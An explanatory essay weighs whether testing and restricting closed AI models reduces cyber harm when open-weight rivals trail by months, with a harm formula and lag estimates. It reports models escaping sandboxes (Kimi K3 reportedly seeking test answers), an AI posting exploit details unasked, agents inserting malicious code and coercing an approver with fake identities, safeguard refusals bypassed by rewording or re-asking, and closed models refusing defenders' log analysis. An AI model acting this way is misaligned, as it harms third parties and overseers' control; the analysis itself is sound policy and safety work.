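# Does testing and restricting closed AI models matter when comparable open-weight models exist?

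## What is tested, what is withheld, and why open-weight models raise doubts

The behaviour of a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, depends on its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access through apps and programming interfaces. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

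Before releasing a closed model, the large companies usually test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They sometimes limit who may use the model because of the results. In 2026, open-weight models came within months of the best closed ones and matched them on some measures. If a hacker can download a model that is nearly as good, it isn't obvious what testing and restricting the closed one achieves.

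### What publishing the weights changes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that nobody can alter or retire. Outsiders can also study the model's internal workings. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier.

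The same properties take away most of what a developer can do about misuse. Every request to a closed model passes through servers the developer controls, so the developer can log it, check it with a classifier (a separate program that flags dangerous requests or answers), ban the account, fix the safeguards when someone finds a way around them, or withdraw the model. When a user runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer never sees the request. The developer can ship a filter with the weights, but the user can leave it off.

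Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the model when its weights are released. Users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of modified models that people have made for this purpose. AISI had little need for fine-tuning when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

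A developer can also recall a closed model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading over three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

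Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that still works, at least in part, after a model's weights are published. Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's figures. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Leaving the material out therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the rest is available to anyone who downloads the model.

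### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task that would matter to an attacker and records how far it gets. AISI's cyber tests come in two formats. The first is a set of short tasks, 70 of them in the July comparison, which range in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to someone with ten years in the field. They include finding flaws in software, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, though, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker. A model that finishes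 has shown that it can take over a small, badly defended company network, which is worrying, but not that it can break into a well-defended one such as a bank's.

Testers often switch off the developer's safeguards to learn the most the model could do if they failed. The British institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with the closed American models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When such a test compares closed and open-weight models, the closed model's score is for a version that ordinary customers cannot buy, while the open-weight model's score reflects roughly what anyone can have.

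A strong hacking model with its filters off is a hazard, so testers run it in a sandbox, an environment with no intended route to real systems. Containment testing can show what the model is able to do and whether it stays inside, which depends on how well the sandbox is sealed as well as on how the model behaves.

One test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, produced findings about both ability and behaviour. A simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and according to Futurism the researcher found out from an unexpected email. This is a finding about ability, since the model was following instructions. The model then posted about the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked, which is a finding about behaviour.

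Models can also get out of sealed test environments without being asked to. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that Kimi K3 got onto the internet through a configuration error in its test environment, with no reported harm. Constantin writes that it was looking for the answers to the test.

Some tests deliberately give models access to the internet. In late July 2026, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents (models working on their own over many steps) took action against real people and organisations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this was not a sandbox escape, because the testers had left internet access on deliberately. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had breached the model-sharing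 site Hugging Face during an evaluation.

These episodes are examples of loss of control, in which a model causes harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They differ from misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. An open-weight rival matters for misuse because a criminal can pick whichever model is easier to get, but it does not make a closed model that acts against those intentions any safer on the network where it runs. Most of the doubts about testing and restraint are about misuse, even when people state them in general terms.

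### From testing to restraint

Testing gives a developer information about a model, and restraint is one possible response. A company can also publish alarming scores and release the model anyway, or hold a model back without having tested it much. Restraint takes four main forms, all of which occurred in 2026.

An example of withholding is Anthropic's announcement on April 7 that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company decided this because the model was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because other developers would soon have models that could do the same. Anthropic let a group of vetted organisations use the model for defence, which is an example of trusted access. Since October it has run this as a standing programme with three tiers, to which security professionals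 apply.

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model with safeguards to the public in June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the public would get Fable 5 while vetted partners got Mythos 5. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. When a Fable 5 user raises certain risky topics, the system passes the request to an older, weaker model. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the redirected requests are harmless.

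The remaining form is delay, and the example comes from an open-weight developer. In August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners would work with the model and the company would strengthen its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted Z.ai's admission that it could not control what people did with the model after release. A closed developer can loosen or tighten its restrictions month by month, as Anthropic did between April and June, but Z.ai could no longer restrict GLM-5.3 once it had published the weights.

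Two weeks is also a short delay by industry standards. Chinese developers often sell access to a model first and publish the weights later, with no safety reason given. The wait was three days for GLM-5.2, going by the dates in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). It was eleven days for Kimi K3, whose weights arrived on July 27, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). For Kimi K3.1 Pro it was almost two weeks, judging from *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026).

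The releases that matter most for the argument are these:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Vetted partners only |
| June 9 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Vetted partners; the public got Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards |
| June 13 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Subscribers; open weights on June 16 |
| July 16 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Customers; open weights on July 27 |
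| August 14 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Customers and security partners; open weights after a planned two-week hold |
| October 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Customers; open weights in early November |

### The objection

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) is the bluntest statement of the doubt. It appeared on June 26, ten days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, was responding to a warning from the "Five Eyes" cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. He agreed with the agencies and drew a conclusion about policy.

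Uren starts by observing that open-weight models are already useful to attackers. An independent evaluation had found an earlier Kimi model competitive on structured hacking tasks with closed models released only a month or two before it. He then describes a case that the security firm OALABS Research had just published, in which a young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The man was not a sophisticated criminal, and had even edited his CV on the compromised server from which he launched the attacks. His prompts were vague, and the models supplied the details. Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally.

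Safeguards did little to stop the hacker. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request more mildly and said he had permission. Uren thinks this is because an authorised security test and a crime look alike from the outside. He calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, and focus on fixing insecure systems.

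A stronger version of Uren's argument is that publishing a model's weights is permanent and reaches every country at once, so limits on misuse are only as effective as those of the least careful developer with a comparable model. Criminals will use that developer's model, while everyone else's caution burdens people who follow the rules. For example, DataNorth's *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.2* reports that US export rules forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals on June 12. Four days later, the weights of GLM-5.2 were freely available worldwide. A security researcher quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* worried that limits on American models would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate threats.

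This is a serious argument, but the evidence Uren had in June doesn't fully support his headline. Every break-in in the Addis Ababa case used closed models. Uren expects that an open-weight model could have done the job, which is plausible, but he cites no test of it. The case does show that light safeguards fail against a hacker who is willing to lie, but that would be just as true if no open-weight models existed. If the problem is that nobody can judge a request without knowing who is asking, that seems to support trusted access, where the developer first checks who is asking, more than it undermines restraint as such.

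Mythos's abilities also go beyond ordinary hacking. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Uren concedes that the Kimi model was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

### What "comparable" can mean

A good part of the disagreement turns on what people mean when they call an open-weight model comparable to a closed one.

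People who call an open-weight model comparable to a closed one may mean that it is equal on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best claim to this. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison calls this the first time an open-weight model has come so close. Such an average helps an office decide which model to buy, but it includes many skills that are of no use to an attacker.

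People who call an open-weight model comparable may mean that it equals closed models in one dangerous ability, and average scores can badly mislead about that. In July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* described the model as performing at frontier level across the company's tests, behind only two closed models. Yet UK AISI and CAISI could not get it to produce a full exploit for any of 41 known browser flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. Even hacking is too broad a category. In the benchmark table that Z.ai published with *GLM-5.3*, the model is slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but more than 20 points behind both at turning flaws into working attacks.

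Or they may mean that the open-weight model matches an earlier closed one. The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to catch up with a closed one, and the lead time is the part of the lag that defenders can use to prepare. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2's lag in hacking ability was four to seven months. On this reading, Uren can be right that everyone will soon have the abilities of today's closed models, even while Anthropic is holding back something that nobody can download yet. When he wrote, Mythos Preview was less than three months old, and the best open-weight model matched closed models released before Mythos Preview. AISI declined to extrapolate from its results to whether, or how soon, open-weight developers would repeat the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview.

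## How to calculate what restraint prevents

A developer that holds a model back prevents only the harm that people would have done with that model and can't do some other way. Estimating that harm means comparing two scenarios. In the first, the developer sells the model to everybody as soon as it is ready. In the second, it withholds the model or adds strong safeguards, and some months later another company publishes the weights of an equivalent model. The harm prevented is the total harm in the first scenario minus the total in the second.

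A lot of that difference depends on when the equivalent appears, and the developer doesn't choose that date.

### The marginal-risk framework

The usual tool for this comparison is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The paper applies this framework, which was designed to judge open-weight models, to two threats: software that finds security flaws automatically, and faked sexual images of real people.

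1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers had been finding flaws for years with fuzzers, tools that feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. People had been faking sexual images with Photoshop.
3. List the existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for reporting flaws, or the takedown of images by online platforms.
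4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully automated flaw-finding with one. For images the evidence was plentiful, because people were fine-tuning open models to depict particular victims.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Defenders can use flaw-finding tools too, whereas many of the image models run on a phone and nobody can recall them.
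6. Write down the uncertainties and assumptions.

They concluded that open-weight models added little risk when used to find software flaws but considerable risk when used to fake images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete.

The verdict on flaw-finding dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold. Kapoor and colleagues stated that they assumed, among other things, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption is no longer safe, because Mythos Preview has since found thousands of serious flaws. The sixth step is useful because a later reader can see from the stated assumptions which part of the analysis to redo.

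Most of the framework also applies to closed models, but the baseline is harder to establish. An open release can be judged against the world as it is that day, but judging restraint means counting open-weight models as part of the existing risk, including models that don't exist yet. The second step therefore requires forecasting what other companies will publish and when. The defences in the third step change too, because defenders may use the wait to prepare. There is also less evidence to work with, since a withheld model has test results but no record of incidents from public use.

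Mistakes are easier to correct, though, since a developer that has been too cautious with a closed model can still release it.

Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, partly because legitimate and criminal hacking can look alike, as Uren argued. Any calculation therefore has to estimate how much misuse the restrictions block.

### A simple formula

The following calculation is an illustration, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic. Suppose a new closed model has a dangerous ability, and criminals would do B units of extra harm a month if anyone could use the model. Restraint blocks a share s of this harm for L months, until an open-weight model with the same ability appears. After that, restraint blocks nothing, but defenders have had time to prepare, which removes a share d of the harm from then on. The calculation covers H months in total.

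Without restraint, the harm comes to BH. With it, the harm is (1 − s)BL during the lag and (1 − d)B(H − L) afterwards. Subtracting the second history from the first gives the harm avoided, V:

V = sBL + dB(H − L)

With B = 10, s = 0.8 and H = 24, unrestrained harm would be 240 units over two years. The table shows how much of that harm restraint prevents.

| Case | L (months) | d | Blocked during the lag | Removed later by preparation | V |
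|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight equivalent after six months | 6 | 0.1 | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| Open-weight equivalent after two months | 2 | 0.03 | 16 | 6.6 | 22.6 |
| Open-weight equivalent already out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint stretches the lag from six months to seven | 7 | 0.1 | 56 | 17 | 73 |

With a six-month lag, which is within AISI's range for GLM-5.2, restraint prevents a little over a quarter of the harm. With a two-month lag, it prevents less, because safeguards have less time to block misuse and defenders have less time to prepare. If an equivalent open-weight model is already available, restraint prevents no misuse, as Uren argues.

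The last row covers the possibility that restraint slows imitators. An extra month of lag prevents a further B(s − d) of harm, or 7 units here, because restraint blocks four fifths of that month's harm, while preparation alone would remove a tenth.

The result depends heavily on s. In the Addis Ababa break-ins, the closed models' safeguards barely slowed the hacker. If s were 0.1, which seems generous for safeguards like those, the six-month case would yield 24 units, three quarters of them from preparation.

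*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how one might estimate B for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the loss per success, then compares the result with and without AI. It adjusts the total with a multiplier that depends on how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a public programming interface, less than 1 for vetted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. It serves much the same purpose as s, and the paper describes its values as illustrative.

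The calculation uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a new model raised that cost by 1% (an invented figure), B would be roughly $420 million a month, and the six-month case would avoid about $2.8 billion. Using the ends of the interval instead gives $550 million or $5.5 billion, a range that doesn't include uncertainty about the 1%.

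### Testing the assumptions

Constant harm is the least realistic assumption. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, so harm probably starts low and climbs. Suppose it rises steadily from zero to 20 units a month over the two years, which keeps the total at 240. If criminals can practise on weaker models in the meantime, they keep learning during the lag, and restraint avoids only 34.5 units in the six-month case. If each attacker starts learning only on getting the model, restraint sets most of them back by six months and avoids about 99 units. The constant-harm answer of 66 lies between these, and there is no good evidence on which is closer to the truth.

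The formula also assumes that every attacker switches to the open-weight model on the day it appears. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list three conditions for this in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Attackers would need to know that the open-weight model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using it together with the closed model. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

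The hardware needed to run a large open-weight model may keep some attackers from switching to one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Hosting companies reduce this obstacle by running open-weight models for paying customers. But if some attackers stay with the closed model, its safeguards keep working after the lag ends. If those safeguards stopped a tenth of the later harm that preparation doesn't prevent, V would rise from 66 to about 82.

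Other attackers won't wait for the lag to end. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights, distil a closed model or buy access through intermediaries, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. So s is an average over very different attackers. It might be high for a teenager and close to zero for an intelligence agency, and 0.8 is far too optimistic if most of the harm comes from agencies.

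The main result of Commey's model is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the formula above, that would make d negative, because defenders would be less prepared in the later period than if everyone had had the model from the start. With d at −0.1, the six-month case avoids 30 units. If s is also as low as 0.2, V is −6, which means restraint has made things worse.

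Defenders lost out in this way after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The company's response team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial closed models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey is cautious about what to infer from this case because nobody measured how often such refusals happen or ran a matched comparison of the models.

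Refusals like these burden legitimate users, but the formula sets that burden at zero. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their framework, which does not weigh benefits against risks and so cannot settle a release decision by itself. The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that the burden is large, because businesses and researchers end up renting tools from a few companies and can't properly inspect or adapt them.

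One way to include this is to subtract a fixed amount for every month the restrictions last. Restraint breaks even at a deduction of 11 units a month with a six-month lag (66 divided by 6) and 11.3 with a two-month lag. A shorter lag reduces both the benefit and the total deduction, so it doesn't by itself make restraint not worthwhile. Keeping the restrictions for the full two years does, because the break-even deduction falls to 2.75 units a month with a six-month lag and to less than 1 with a two-month lag. Unless many attackers are slow to switch, a developer should loosen its restrictions once an equivalent open-weight model is out.

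*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the harm from delay in a more elaborate model, in which attackers race to exploit flaws while defenders race to patch them. When both sides get a better AI model on the same day, attacks become more frequent and defenders gain little, because writing an exploit takes fewer steps than writing a patch, testing it and getting users to install it. Defenders gain when they have the better AI model and attackers don't. For Mythos Preview, the calculation gives an ideal head start for defenders of about 168 days.

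The 168-day figure is less reliable than it looks. The inputs on what each model can do came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cost of delay themselves. They also assumed that attackers would stay a generation behind for the whole head start. The figure is therefore an estimate of how much lead time defenders could use if no open-weight developer cuts it short.

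### Why each new frontier model restarts the calculation

The formula covers one model over two years, but a leading company will release several more in that time. This matters because better chips and algorithms keep making training cheaper, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

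Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead. If an ability, X, requires a certain level of performance, the biggest spender gets it first, then a smaller company, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender may have reached Y, an ability that requires more performance. People who say that open-weight models have caught up usually mean that these models can do X, but a company deciding whether to hold back its newest model has to consider Y.

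Each new dangerous ability therefore needs its own B, s, L and d. If four closed models are released six months apart, and each adds 10 units of harm a month through a new dangerous ability, with a six-month lag every time, restraint avoids 228 of 600 units over the same two years, compared with 66 for a single model. The remaining 372 units are still more than the 240 that a single model would have caused without restraint, so restraint can prevent more harm each year even as the world becomes more dangerous.

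Pilz and colleagues mostly assume that everyone trains their own models. An ability spreads much faster when weights are published, because users then only have to pay to run the model. This shortens the lag for X, but the leader can still reach Y first. The leader's advantage would end if performance reached a ceiling, a point beyond which improvement makes no practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits reached one in the early 2000s, at over 99% accuracy. If hacking had a ceiling and open-weight models reached it, later closed models would add no new harm for restraint to prevent. The jump in hacking ability with Mythos Preview suggests that hacking had not reached a ceiling before April 2026.

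If an analyst keeps restarting the calculation, comparing each new model only with the latest one available, each step can look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a long series of small additions could end in the release of something unacceptably dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection to using existing models as the only baseline. Company safety policies differ on which baseline they use. The formula is a reasonable guide to what one decision changes, but someone also has to track the combined effect of many decisions.

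### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not apply to loss of control, because a comparable open-weight model doesn't make a misbehaving closed model safer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, where adding a second such model could double the risk. Testing a closed model for loss-of-control risk can therefore be very valuable even when V is zero for misuse.

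The formula also leaves out norms, because it treats other developers' behaviour as fixed apart from the one-month delay in the last row of the table. The lag grows for everyone's models if one company's restraint persuades others to test more or publish later, and it shrinks if companies copy each other's shortcuts.

The formula also assumes that B and s are known, but a developer doesn't know them when it finishes training a model and has to find them out by testing. Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous ability, restraint prevents 66 units of harm when the model has it, and restraint takes 30 units of benefit from legitimate users whether or not the model is dangerous. Restraining every model then loses 16.8 units per model on average, and restraining none gains nothing. Testing every model and restraining only the dangerous ones gains 7.2 units per model if the test is accurate,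 so testing can make restraint worthwhile even when restraining every model would not be.

Testing also determines when the lead time starts. As Pilz and colleagues note, a developer that doesn't test rigorously may learn of a dangerous ability only after the public has the model. Defenders then get no warning, even if open-weight models are far behind.

Capability tests can't measure some of the inputs. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from people who could attack only if a model were public. AISI estimates the lag by comparing release dates, but a particular attacker may get a comparable model earlier or later than that.

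## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers have measured the lag, L in the formula, more often than the other inputs. Their estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months, depending on which abilities they tested and how.

### How to measure a lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same test, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. For general ability, the test is often an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into a single score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150.

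Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored only 1.6 points lower than Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 had scored that much lower, the method would have matched it with GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so a score that low is possible.

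An average over several models is therefore more reliable than the lag of a single model. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 index points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. One model's lag can easily move by three months, so a one-month rise in the average is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

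A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks used a finer version of the method. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and by eight to ten months on private ones. The gap on both kinds was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

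All these figures describe gaps that have already closed. In May 2026 nobody could measure how long open-weight developers would take to match Mythos Preview, because none had done it yet. A company deciding whether to hold back a new model needs to know how long its lead will last, but it can only assume that the next gap will resemble the last few.

### Estimates for hacking

AISI's July comparison used the 70 short tasks and the simulated company network. The short tasks span four levels of difficulty, with 18, 25, 19 and 8 tasks from easiest to hardest. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the strongest closed models at hacking four months earlier.

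GLM-5.2 did less well on the 32-step network attack, which AISI ran ten times per model with up to 100 million tokens a run. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. This result and the previous one are the two ends of AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

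AISI trusts the short tasks more, partly because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model comparable to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind closed models in hacking and six months behind overall. CAISI combined results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from exam scoring that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability.

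A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in capability on the day of release. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were tested with some of their safeguards off.

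Kimi K3 arrived a month after GLM-5.2 and did better. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench at 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 could earn that score without producing a full exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the browser crash.

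On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the real gap is probably larger than the difference in step counts.

Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). If a single success counts as catching up, an open-weight developer caught up a little over three months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. If catching up means succeeding as often as the best closed models, open-weight models had not done so by July, when the two best publicly released closed models finished the attack in six and seven of ten runs and no open-weight model came close.

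GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, produced the widest disagreement. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic against Mythos Preview and concluded that both models are strong at building complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the two models' results as close. If close counts as caught up, the lag is between four and five months, depending on whether it is measured to GLM-5.3's announcement or to the release of its weights. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of a competitor, but here it was conceding that the competitor had nearly caught up. Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI's assessment of September 17, which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

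Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap for GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. It uses a version of the ECI for hacking, on which GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both estimates could be right, because GLM-5.3 may be stronger at exploits than at hacking in general. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments.

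### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is dated December 8 and used three new simulated networks with better security than the old one. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for each network.

In "Doing Life", the model starts inside a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with live antivirus on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In "Doing Life Advanced", the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can reach only a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 never got past step 21. Their average performance was similar.

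The hardest network, "Zero Energy", has no planted entry point, and a security review had found no way to take it over. Both models failed all 12 of their attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank two models that succeed once, twice or three times, so these results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at hacking. They do support AISI's conclusion that the models are comparable at this kind of attack. AISI did not test exploit development this time. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's own tests, another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the exploit tasks, against 81% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

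Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. That figure could be too low, because the lag is supposed to be measured from the earliest closed model with the same score. If Mythos Preview could have scored as well in April, the lag would be six and a half months.

Closed models had also improved again by then. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards off, took over the hardest network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never took it over.

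### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the estimates. For CAISI and for Fasano and colleagues, the lag is the time between the release dates of the models they matched.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average of several models | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average of several models | 4 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | General ability, public tests | 4–6 |
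| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | General ability, private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, network attack | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3, building exploits | 4–5 |
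| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking benchmarks | 6–7 |
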